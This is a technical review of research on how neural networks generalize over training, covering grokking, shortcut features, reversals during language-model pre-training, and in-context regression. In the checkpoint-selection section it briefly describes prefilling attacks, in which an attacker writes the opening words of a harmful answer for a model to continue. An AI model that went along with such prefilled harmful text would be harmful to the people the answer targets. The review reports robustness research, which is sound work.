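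Grokking is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the network discards a memorized table rather than a shortcut. A memorized table has to grow with every additional training example, whereas a shortcut such as comparing words or checking the background does not. Grokking therefore shows that longer training can fix a severe case of overfitting, but not whether it also ends reliance on a cue that works throughout the training distribution.

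### Weight decay and the timing of the switch

Once the network has memorized the training pairs, the loss changes its weights very little. Further change comes mainly from weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The angle algorithm fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay gradually removes the memorized solution. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, less weight decay delayed grokking, and grokking did not happen without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a penalty or disturbance that discourages complicated solutions).

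*Omnigrok* (2022) predicts how long generalization is delayed. If weight decay is the only force acting, weights shrink exponentially at a rate γ, and shrinking from size w₀ to size w₁ takes ln(w₀/w₁)/γ steps. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. *Omnigrok* tested this on modular addition and found deviations at both extremes. Very strong weight decay disrupted training, and networks with very weak weight decay generalized sooner than predicted.

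Later experiments suggest that the effect is more conditional. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that models grokked addition modulo 97 only within a narrow range of weight decay, and that too little or too much prevented generalization. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) similarly describes weight decay as a threshold for forming the angle algorithm.

The amount of data also matters. According to the circuit-efficiency account, which *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) summarizes, the general algorithm becomes more efficient than memorization above a critical dataset size, because memorizing more pairs requires larger weights, while the angle algorithm needs weights of the same size however many pairs it covers. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data the delay disappears, and training and test loss fall together.

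Singular learning theory is consistent with the falling LLC estimates that Cullen and colleagues found during grokking, but it has been less successful at predicting when grokking happens. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested a formula from chemistry in which the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, only 168 grokked. Among those, the relationship had the predicted direction but explained little of the variation. A repeat on the toy model of superposition was inconclusive.

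### Whether the general solution lasts

Nanda and colleagues' network stayed stable for the 26,000 steps that remained after cleanup. Other experiments have produced reversals. Varma and colleagues, who proposed the circuit-efficiency account in 2023, predicted and observed what they call ungrokking, in which a network that has grokked returns to poor test accuracy when training continues on a dataset below the critical size. Ungrokking requires a change in the data, so it isn't a case of longer training on a fixed distribution.

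In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Prakash and Martin trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy rose late in training, then collapsed even later while training accuracy stayed perfect. Late generalization therefore need not be permanent, but because the network saw the same images many times, the result provides little evidence about training on fresh examples.

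### Shortcuts that fail on a minority of examples

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines how fast training corrects a shortcut that is sometimes wrong, using a case small enough to solve by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The general feature always equals y. The shortcut feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. A classifier multiplies the general feature by a weight g and the shortcut feature by a weight s, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the total.

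The margin of an example is y times this total, so a positive margin means a correct answer. It is g + s when the shortcut is right and g − s when it is wrong. With a loss of e^(−margin) on each example, the average is

p·e^−(g + s) + (1 − p)·e^−(g − s).

If both weights start at zero and training takes infinitely small steps, then after time t

g + s = ln(1 + 2pt)

g − s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Half the difference between these two lines gives s, and half their sum gives g. The weight on the shortcut never falls. It rises toward ½·ln(p/(1 − p)) and stops there, while the weight on the general feature keeps growing roughly as ln t. Only the ratio between them declines, and for large t it is about ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2·ln t). For a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the numbers are:

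| Training time t | General weight g | Shortcut weight s | Ratio s/g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.083 |

Halving the ratio from 0.17 takes a thousand times as much training because the updates shrink along with the loss. At the start, every example contributes equally to the updates, and the classifier learns the correlation. By the time the exceptions dominate the updates, every example's contribution is tiny.

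The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is the more usual choice for classifiers. It has no equally neat solution, but solving its equations numerically gives a ratio of 0.174 at t = 1,000, compared with 0.171 above, and the same logarithmic rate. (The upper bound that Nagarajan and colleagues print for this case has the fraction p/(1 − p) upside down, which would make it negative. The rate is unaffected.)

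Because g is larger than s at every t above zero, the classifier gets even the exceptions right from the start, and reversing the correlation at test time causes no errors by itself. Errors appear only if the cue is also stronger than it was in training, by a factor of more than 2.2 at t = 10, 5.8 at t = 1,000 and 12 at t = 1,000,000. Longer training therefore makes this classifier more robust, but with steeply diminishing returns.

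To check that neural networks are affected too, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. This adds no new images, so it changes only how often the cue agrees with the label. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and photographs of objects.

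On real data, a classifier can keep relying on a shortcut no matter how long it trains. Given unlimited time, a linear classifier trained this way approaches the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In the two-feature example, that solution ignores the shortcut. But in image data, Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more examples takes larger weights. Using the shortcut for the majority of examples and the general features mainly for the exceptions can then keep the weights smaller.

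Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions with general features, divided by the size needed to fit everything that way. Ignoring small terms, the max-margin weight on a cue with values +1 and −1 is at least 1 − 2√r. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the cue lowers a margin by at least 1.2 and turns a correct answer with a margin of 1 into a wrong one. In this case, further training moves the classifier toward a solution that depends on the shortcut.

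Removing the correlations may not be enough either. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset with no spurious correlations they could think of between its interpretable factors. Their classifiers still did worse outside the training distribution than inside it.

### Shortcuts that never fail in training

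If p = 1, the two-feature equations give g − s = 0 at all times, so the ratio stays at 1. The two features then cancel out on an example with the cue reversed. If the cue is stronger, with values +2 and −2, its weight is always twice the general one, and a reversed example gets a margin of g − 4g = −3g. The classifier is wrong on every such example, and more training makes it more confident in those wrong answers.

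Shah and colleagues (2020) studied neural networks trained on data in which a simple feature and a complex feature each predict the label perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that gradient descent is biased toward the simple feature. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) call the mechanism gradient starvation. Once one feature has brought the loss close to zero, almost no gradient is left for learning the others. In this situation, simplicity bias makes shortcuts permanent, although it was supposed to make them temporary.

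Yet networks do sometimes abandon a shortcut that fits every training example. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as turning statements into questions. A network could turn "The dog can sleep" into "Can the dog sleep?" by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, but the correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules differ on "The dog that has eaten can sleep", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Has the dog that eaten can sleep?" Although the training questions fit both rules, the transformers came to follow the correct one, long after their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences had levelled off. Networks of medium depth did this best.

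This is better evidence for the position than modular addition, because the networks gave up a real shortcut that worked throughout the training distribution. The results may differ from those of Shah and colleagues because of which rule is simpler. Shah and colleagues designed their shortcut to be the simple feature. A transformer that has to represent clauses anyway may need little extra to move the right verb, and a preference for simple solutions would then favor the general rule even though the loss does not.

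## The case that data and capacity matter more than duration

Murty and colleagues' transformers stopped using the first-auxiliary shortcut late in training, but whether that happens depends on the rest of the training data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers on the same task, with 50 random seeds for each version of the data. The questions always fitted both the shortcut and the correct rule, but Qin and colleagues varied the statements that the models also learned to repeat. When no statement had a clause in the middle, such as "that has eaten" in "The dog that has eaten can sleep", all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule. When every statement had one, the runs strongly favored the correct rule. Duration can't explain the difference, because all the runs lasted 300,000 steps and reached 100% accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences.

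The third position, which generalizes from results like this, is that longer training has no fixed tendency in either direction, and that recent data help determine which competing circuits (the parts of a network that carry out particular computations) get capacity.

### Data and chance at equal loss

When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, some runs settled on a rule and others never did. The settled runs ended with either 0% or 100% accuracy on questions where the rules disagree. In the other runs, accuracy on those questions kept swinging during training, while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

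Qin and colleagues found that the variety of grammatical structures among the statements with clauses in the middle also mattered. With fewer than 5 distinct structures, the models memorized them and couldn't handle new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the correct rule. More variety made the models settle on a rule, but not always the correct one. When 99% of the statements were of the simple kind, more variety in the remaining 1% made the models settle on the shortcut.

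On this account, a model switches late from a shortcut to a general rule only if some training examples favor one rule and some favor the other. Otherwise, it learns one of the rules straight away. Qin and colleagues studied small networks with a vocabulary of 72 words, and they caution that the findings may not hold at larger scale.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that variety has a similar effect. In its most biased training data, each token always played the same role, so a model could memorize roles instead of learning the rule. When the test reversed the roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but models with a larger vocabulary passed, even though the shortcut had always worked in training. A plausible reason is that memorizing roles takes more capacity when there are more tokens, while the rule takes the same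 amount.

Chance can matter as much as data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT base 100 times on MNLI, the sentence-pair data used for the word-overlap results. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. Scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on the ordinary test, but from 5% to 55% on HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. In the simplest cases, where the second sentence swaps the subject and object, they ranged from 0% to 66%.

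That spread is as large as the effect of longer training that Bandel and colleagues found in the same model. Taking medians over six runs gives their result some protection, but comparing one short run with one long run would show very little. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many minima that training is about equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up.

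### Competition for limited capacity

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) develop a theory in which a network must allocate limited capacity in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and counted how many facts the model could recall. In a model with 70 million parameters, recall stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and began to climb steadily only above 30%. With biographies at 20%, recall was still near zero after training 16 times longer, by which point the model had processed each biography about 3,000 times.

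Their explanation is that a trained model spends each unit of capacity where it lowers the total loss most. Let r be the share of biographies and M the model's capacity. Each unit spent on biographies lowers the loss on them by a constant amount v, because every fact is equally common. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as A/M^α, the last unit spent there lowers it by about αA/M^(α+1). In simplified form, the biographies are then worth storing only if

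r·v > (1 − r)·αA/M^(α+1).

A larger model crosses this threshold at a smaller share, because its last unit of capacity improves performance on web text less. Training time doesn't appear in the condition, since the theory assumes a model that already makes the best use of its capacity.

Storing facts differs from choosing between rules, although Gu and colleagues did find similar thresholds when models learned from the rare data to calculate the slope between two points, which is closer to a general rule. Even so, the theory describes where training ends up and doesn't explain why a model would switch back and forth along the way.

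In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute a model's success at learning a task to both competition for capacity and chance. They replaced the top of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with random weights 80 times and retrained the model each time on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs failed and others succeeded, and above 20% they all succeeded. A model three times the size succeeded every time at 10%. The probability of success therefore depended on data and model size, while near the threshold the random seed determined whether a particular run succeeded.

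Duration still somewhat affects how much the seed matters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds drifted apart early in training and later slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did.

### Sudden reversals in pre-training

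Wen and colleagues looked for competition between general and shallow rules in full-scale pre-training. They tested checkpoints from two open model families, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). The training runs used 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal amount of data.

Their six main tests use prompts that can lead the model to a shallow answer. In one, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to count upward: 8 − 7 is 1, 1 + 1 is 2, 192 − 189 is 3, and so on. It ends with an unsolved problem, such as 68 − 60. A model that continues the count gives the next number in the sequence, while a model that does the arithmetic gives 8.

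In a second test, the prompt labels dozens of favorable film reviews as negative and unfavorable ones as positive, then presents a new review to label. If the new review is favorable, the general answer is "negative", which matches the examples, and the shallow answer is "positive", which matches the usual meaning of the words. A third test uses no examples. It states that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, then asks for the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, and the tempting one is 10 cents.

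On the counting test, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. By then it had trained on more than three times its compute-optimal budget of about 0.64 trillion tokens. Wen and colleagues found similar reversals, which they call mode-hopping, across their tests and in both model families. When they gave the model 90 facts about Hitler without his name, it named him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. There are only five follow-up questions, so a change on a few of them is enough to cause the swing.

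The reversals show that generalization does not improve steadily, but it can still improve on average. Wen and colleagues conclude that models generalize more often as they get larger and train on more tokens. Duration therefore has an effect in their data, although the reversals make any single checkpoint a poor guide to the next.

The tests also may not measure the kind of generalization that matters for deployment. Few real prompts contain 32 sums with answers in counting order, and a model that labels a glowing review positive despite flipped labels is arguably classifying it correctly. But the tests do show that a model's preference between two available rules can reverse with almost no sign in the loss.

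### Noise, metrics and optimization

Sampling error is too small to explain the collapse. The counting test has 494 questions, so chance would typically move a score of 81% by about two points. Wen and colleagues also ran ten ordinary datasets through the same procedure, and scores on those datasets stayed stable.

Other researchers have found ordinary scores less stable. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores kept fluctuating on most kinds of task, and larger models were not consistently more stable. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* likewise describes sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual texts while the overall loss falls smoothly. But in Nishida and colleagues' largest model, the standard deviation of scores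 over the last fifth of checkpoints did not exceed 2.9 points in any task category.

These results are consistent with each other if many individual answers are unstable. The questions on an ordinary benchmark have little in common, so changes in both directions mostly cancel out. The questions in the counting test all invite the same kind of mistake, so a small shift in the model's tendency to make it can flip hundreds of answers at once.

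Measuring accuracy could exaggerate such a shift, because accuracy drops abruptly when the right answer becomes even slightly less probable than the wrong one. Wen and colleagues therefore also measured the difference between the two answers' probabilities and found the same reversals.

They also tested whether the reversals were a side effect of the optimizer bouncing around a low-loss region. One more training step barely changed the answers, even with a very large step size. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

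One step is a weak test, however, since 20 billion tokens of training separate the checkpoints in the counting example. Over many steps, even a tiny change to a model's weights can alter many of its predictions. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) copied a checkpoint of a 77-million-parameter model, changed the copy's weights slightly (by 10⁻⁵ on their scale), and trained both versions on identical data. After 200 steps, the two models disagreed on 35.7% of their top predictions, though their losses were nearly the same.

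The data could not have caused that disagreement, so amplified accidents are a rival explanation to the claim that recent data determine the outcome. But this explanation also has gaps. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the disagreement was only about 2.3% and came mainly from near-ties, where changes for better and worse roughly balance. In one comparison, 28 of 200 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at 56.0%. A drop from 81% to 0% requires nearly all the changes to be in the same direction. Liu and colleagues did not run Wen and colleagues' tests, and nobody appears to have repeated those tests independently.

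### Model size and differences between datasets

If general and shallow circuits compete for space, larger models should generalize more reliably, and they do at the same number of tokens. On a letter-counting test in which all the example answers were the same, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored near 0% throughout pre-training. The 32-billion-parameter model often overcame such patterns, though it still fell back on them at times, mostly on harder tasks.

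But a larger model also uses more computation per token. When Wen and colleagues plotted the scores against total computation, the larger models had no advantage. By the usual estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens has used as much computation as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion. Larger models could therefore do better because they use more computation, which longer training also provides.

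The evidence is against the whole network switching at once, as the term "mode" suggests it does. Across checkpoints, scores with flipped labels had a correlation of only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and near zero between sentiment and topic classification. The correlation was strong only between paraphrased versions of the same dataset. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the longer IMDB reviews make the model more likely to rely on words like "happy" and "sad" because they contain more of them. Average correlations were higher in larger models, but a checkpoint that generalizes well on one task may still do badly on another.

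Wen and colleagues have become more cautious about the mechanism. In their original blog post, from May 2026, they described the two behaviors as distinct algorithms in distinct circuits and wrote that the data in each stretch of training decide which circuits win. In the September paper, they wrote that the data "may decide" this. They inferred the circuits from behavior rather than tracing them inside the network, which Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

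### Steering the outcome with data

The best evidence that data can determine which behavior a model settles on comes from a small experiment on the counting test. Wen and colleagues knew which stretches of the original Olmo run had pushed the model toward arithmetic and which toward continuing the count. They continued training an intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model on text selected from one kind of stretch or the other. Each selection moved the model to the intended behavior and kept it there, while with a random selection the model kept switching between the two.

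This is a real intervention, but on a single test, and Wen and colleagues call it preliminary. It shows that selected data can steer a model, but not that ordinary variation in the data caused the reversals in the original run. That run's text was in random order, so neighboring stretches of 20 billion tokens have almost the same composition. If documents average 1,000 tokens and one in 10,000 is of some influential kind, each stretch contains about 2,000 such documents, give or take 45. For a difference of 2% to reverse a model's behavior, the two rules must be almost evenly matched, or the exact order of the documents must matter a great deal.

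### Choosing a checkpoint

If generalization rises and falls during training, the last checkpoint may not be the best one to train further. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training to two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly.

After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning with a small share of safety examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% on robustness to prefilling attacks and the later one 21%. In these attacks, an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final checkpoints from both pre-training and the stage after it, which improved only on tasks like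 those in the fine-tuning data.

The 32-point gap in resistance to attack is large, but it comes from comparing two checkpoints chosen as extremes, plus a few others sampled around them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows that single checkpoints can mislead. On a grammar test, the estimated benefit of a training method changed sign in 6 of 12 comparisons with several checkpoints instead of one. Averages over practical tasks never changed sign. The 32-point result also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, which Wen and colleagues tried without success because the model's written reasoning quickly shrank. A later checkpoint could also adapt worse because long pre-training had made it fragile, regardless of which rules it preferred.

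*No Second Run* (2026) gives partial support. It compared checkpoints before and after fine-tuning and found that scores before fine-tuning don't fully predict how well the models do afterward. By contrast, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pre-training loss predicted performance after fine-tuning well across 36 runs. Both findings can be true, since loss may distinguish models that differ clearly in quality but be of little help in comparing neighboring checkpoints with nearly the same loss.

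### Complexity as a predictor

The loss-complexity tradeoff suggests another way to find good checkpoints, if general rules are the simple ones. Wen and colleagues tested seven measures, most of them intended to capture how complex a model's solution is. One of these, RankMe, estimates how many independent directions the network's internal activations use. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th direction in the total variation, then

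RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which equals k when k directions contribute equally. A low value should mean a simple solution.

No measure predicted generalization reliably. Average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but Wen and colleagues had picked the best layer of the network for each measure, and even random numbers reached 0.4 when selected this way. A measure could work well on one dataset and fail on another. Checkpoints that generalized well had high RankMe in some cases and low in others, even within the same layer.

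In the blog post, Wen and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust simplicity bias and simple stories about phase transitions. It is evidence against the slogan that simpler solutions generalize better. It is weaker evidence against the Bayesian argument, because they did not measure the local learning coefficient and because that argument allows a general rule to be the more complex solution.

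One of the seven measures, the similarity of gradients between examples, comes from *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which changed the optimizer to make gradients from different data sources more alike. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached nearly the same pre-training loss as one trained the standard way, but its accuracy was up to 15% higher on reasoning tasks such as grade-school mathematics. The two models had the same size and training data, so the solution a network finds depends on the training algorithm as well as on data and capacity.

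## Whether a general solution fades when a specialized one fits better

Wen and colleagues had to infer a language model's rules from its answers, because nobody can write down the general rule for such a model or calculate how much specializing would lower its loss. Linear regression inside the prompt is a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what the best general and specialized methods are, so they can check throughout training which one a small transformer resembles.

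### The task and its two best predictors

Each prompt shows the network a series of pairs (x, y), where x is a list of, say, eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The eight coefficients of that sum, written w, are the task, and they stay the same throughout a prompt. The prompt doesn't include w, so the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. Researchers call it in-context learning when a network infers a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights.

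Before training, the researchers draw M tasks at random from a bell curve and use the same tasks for the whole run. M is the task diversity. Every training prompt uses one of these tasks with new x values and new noise. No prompt repeats and the source never changes, so longer training only means more prompts from the same distribution. To test whether a network has learned a general method, the researchers give it new tasks drawn from the same bell curve.

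The best general method is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the earlier x values, y the earlier answers, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a pull toward zero, and it works for any task from the bell curve.

The best specialized method treats every prompt as an instance of one of the M training tasks. It averages their coefficients, giving task m a weight proportional to

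exp(−(squared error of task m on the earlier pairs) / 2σ²).

Suppose there is only one coefficient, the noise variance is 0.25, and the training list contains two tasks, with coefficients 1 and −1. The prompt contains one pair, x = 1 and y = 0.5. Ridge estimates 0.4, and the specialized predictor estimates 0.96, because the pair fits the first task much better than the second. If the true coefficient is 0.5 and nine more such pairs follow, ridge moves to 0.49, while the specialized predictor moves further from the true value, to about 1.

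On the training distribution, however, the specialized predictor always has the lower loss. The guess that minimizes average squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability given the prompt. In training, the only possible tasks are the M on the list, and the specialized predictor computes exactly this average. Any other predictor's expected loss is higher by its average squared difference from the specialized one. For ridge, this difference shrinks as M grows, because a long random list resembles the bell curve, but it never reaches zero for finite M.

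### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained eight-layer transformers on lists of up to about a million tasks. With 64 tasks or fewer, the networks behaved like the specialized predictor and did badly on new tasks. With longer lists, they did much better than the specialized predictor on new tasks but had a higher training loss.

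They then gave the networks more prompts per task, either by using larger batches or by training for twice as many steps. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, this moved the networks away from ridge. Above the threshold, more training on the same tasks brought them closer to ridge, even on the training tasks, where ridge is not the best predictor. If more training always favored the solution that fits better, these networks would have moved away from ridge too.

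A smaller, four-layer network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. To check whether networks trained on more tasks than this needed more time to specialize, Raventós and colleagues trained the small network for 2 million steps, four times as long. The threshold didn't move. With up to 1,024 tasks, the step at which the network was closest to ridge grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks slightly less than doubled it. With more tasks this pattern broke, and the networks were still approaching ridge when training ended. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the difference lies in how the networks learn and not just in how long they trained. They caution that the runs were finite and that the step size shrank toward the end, which would also slow any late change.

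The threshold depends on more than the data. Stronger weight decay lowered it, though performance also got worse. More layers or wider internal representations raised it in the small network, but greater width had no effect in the large one. Problems with 8, 16 and 32 coefficients had thresholds of roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possibilities, which increases exponentially with the number of coefficients.

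### The rise and fall of generalization

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, tracked the loss on new tasks throughout training on the same problem. With 128 to 2,048 training tasks, this loss fell to that of ridge regression and then rose again, while the loss on the training tasks stayed low. They called this "forgetting". With 8 training tasks or fewer, the networks never generalized, and with 4,096 or more, they generalized without forgetting.

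The lists that produced forgetting were exactly those whose networks ended training between the two predictors. Training probably stopped while these networks were still changing from one method to the other, rather than after they had stabilized at a mixture of the two.

Carroll and colleagues studied the change in more detail, with a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million parameters. They trained one network for each value of M, using 150,000 steps of 1,024 prompts each and no weight decay. Every network started from the same random weights, and each longer list of tasks contained all the shorter ones, so differences between the runs came mainly from the number of tasks.

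| Number of tasks | Loss on new tasks during training | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Final behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | No dip toward ridge | 0 to 40 | Specialized |
| 6 and 8 | Partial dip, then a rise | 1,360 to 1,860 | Specialized |
| 16 to 128 | Falls toward ridge, then rises | 2,570 to 14,700 | Specialized |
| 182 and 256 | Falls toward ridge, then partly rises | 24,900 to 29,700 | In between |
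| 362 to 724 | Falls to about the level of ridge | 28,300 to 39,900 | Ridge |
| 1,024 or more | Falls to about the level of ridge | 138,000 to 150,000 | Ridge |

With between 16 and 128 training tasks, the general solution appeared and then disappeared. This is specialization in the strict sense, because performance on new tasks got worse in absolute terms. Overfitting can't explain the decline, because the prompts were fresh throughout training.

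Carroll and colleagues place the threshold at 362 tasks, where the final network behaves like ridge. Raventós and colleagues instead used whether more training moves a network toward ridge or away from it. The networks with 362 to 724 tasks ended near ridge, but their loss on new tasks was lowest before step 40,000. The higher loss afterward could be the start of a slow decline in performance. It could also be noise, since each number of tasks was run only once, or an effect of the step size, which kept increasing until step 50,000. From 1,024 tasks on, the lowest loss came near the end of training, much like the break in the pattern that Raventós and colleagues saw.

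Loss on new tasks could rise for reasons unrelated to specialization, so Carroll and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions on prompts from a training task that all of them shared. Across every checkpoint of every network, they looked for the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second of these directions tracked the difference between ridge and the specialized predictor, although the method used no information about either. Predictions made after only two to four pairs contributed most to this direction, because the two methods disagree most when they have so little evidence. Networks trained on few tasks went straight to the specialized predictor. The more tasks there were, the further the networks' paths first bent toward ridge.

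### Measured complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain these results with the loss-complexity tradeoff. With very few tasks, the specialized solution is both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so a network need not pass through ridge. With a moderate number, the specialized solution is more accurate but more complex, so ridge appears first and then fades. With many tasks, ridge is only slightly less accurate and much simpler, so the network should switch to the specialized solution very late.

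They tested this by estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures a solution's complexity, in the fully trained networks. In the networks that specialized, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and passed the level for ridge at about the point where transience began, as the explanation requires.

Above 32 tasks, however, the LLC of the specialized networks stopped rising, although a network that stores 128 tasks should be more complex than one that stores 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned only an incomplete version of the specialized predictor. The plateau weakens their explanation of why ridge lasts longer with more tasks. They expected the complexity gap to grow and the loss gap to shrink, but from 32 to 128 tasks the measurements support only the shrinking loss gap.

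Researchers also have no estimate of the LLC where it would help most, because they can measure it only in a network that has learned the solution. No network trained on 362 or more tasks learned the specialized solution, so its complexity there is unknown.

Estimates of the LLC during training partly fit the explanation. For some of the smaller lists with transience, the LLC jumped at about the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if the network was moving to a more complex solution. For the larger lists, the jump was faint or absent. The LLC fell in all the networks late in training, which may have hidden the jump.

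### Predicting when the switch comes

The theory behind the LLC doesn't predict when the switch will happen in an actual training run. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose a formula that does. They tested it on linear regression, a classification task and a problem they call balls and urns.

In the balls-and-urns setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The network sees a series of draws and predicts the next one. The general method counts how often each type has appeared, adds one to every count and converts the counts into proportions. With eight types, a type that appeared 3 times in 10 draws gets a probability of 4/18, or 0.22. The specialized method works out which training urns the draws probably came from and uses their mixes to predict the next draw.

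Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network as a weighted average of the two methods. The weight on the specialized method is 1/(1 + e^−η), where η is the log-odds in its favor:

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the loss gap between the two methods on the training distribution. C is the complexity gap, ln 2 · (K_S^β − K_G^β), where K_S and K_G are the complexities of the specialized and general methods. The estimate of each complexity is the compressed size, in bits, of a short program for the method and any stored task list it needs.

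The formula resembles the log-odds from singular learning theory, but its complexity term is constant instead of growing with the logarithm of the sample size, and it includes the exponent 1 − α. A perfect Bayesian learner would have α = 0, with every step adding the same amount of evidence. Real networks learn less from each successive step, and α measures how quickly their progress slows.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated α, β and γ by fitting the formula to trained networks. They did a separate fit for each of 72 combinations of problem, network width and other settings, using 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks each time. They held back 20% of the points for testing. The formula's predictions of the networks' outputs reached a mean R² of 0.97 for linear regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns. Because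 these measures differ, we can't tell from them which problem the formula fits best.

This is a very good fit for three parameters. But the fits cover only prompts from the training distribution, and the held-back points lie within the range of the fitted ones. In three of the classification conditions, compressed size did not reflect which method is easier for a transformer, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the general method's size by five. The fits are therefore better evidence for the shape of the tradeoff than for compressed size as the right measure of complexity.

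The time to transience, N*, is the step at which the two methods have equal weight. Setting η to zero gives γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL = C, and solving for N gives

N* = [C / (γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2. Doubling the complexity gap and halving the loss gap makes the bracket 4 times as large, so N* becomes 16 times as large, compared with 4 times if α is 0. A switch that came at step 10,000 would come at step 160,000 instead. In an experiment of 100,000 steps, the first network would lose its general solution and the second would appear to keep it permanently, although both follow the same formula.

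Longer task lists both widen the complexity gap and narrow the loss gap, so N* should grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found this in balls and urns. Raventós and colleagues found that the time at which a network is closest to ridge grows only as M^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks, M, less than doubles it. N* is a different point, where the network is halfway to the specialized method. Both results could hold if, as the number of tasks grows, networks start leaving the general solution only a little later but take much longer to leave it. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two results come from different problems.

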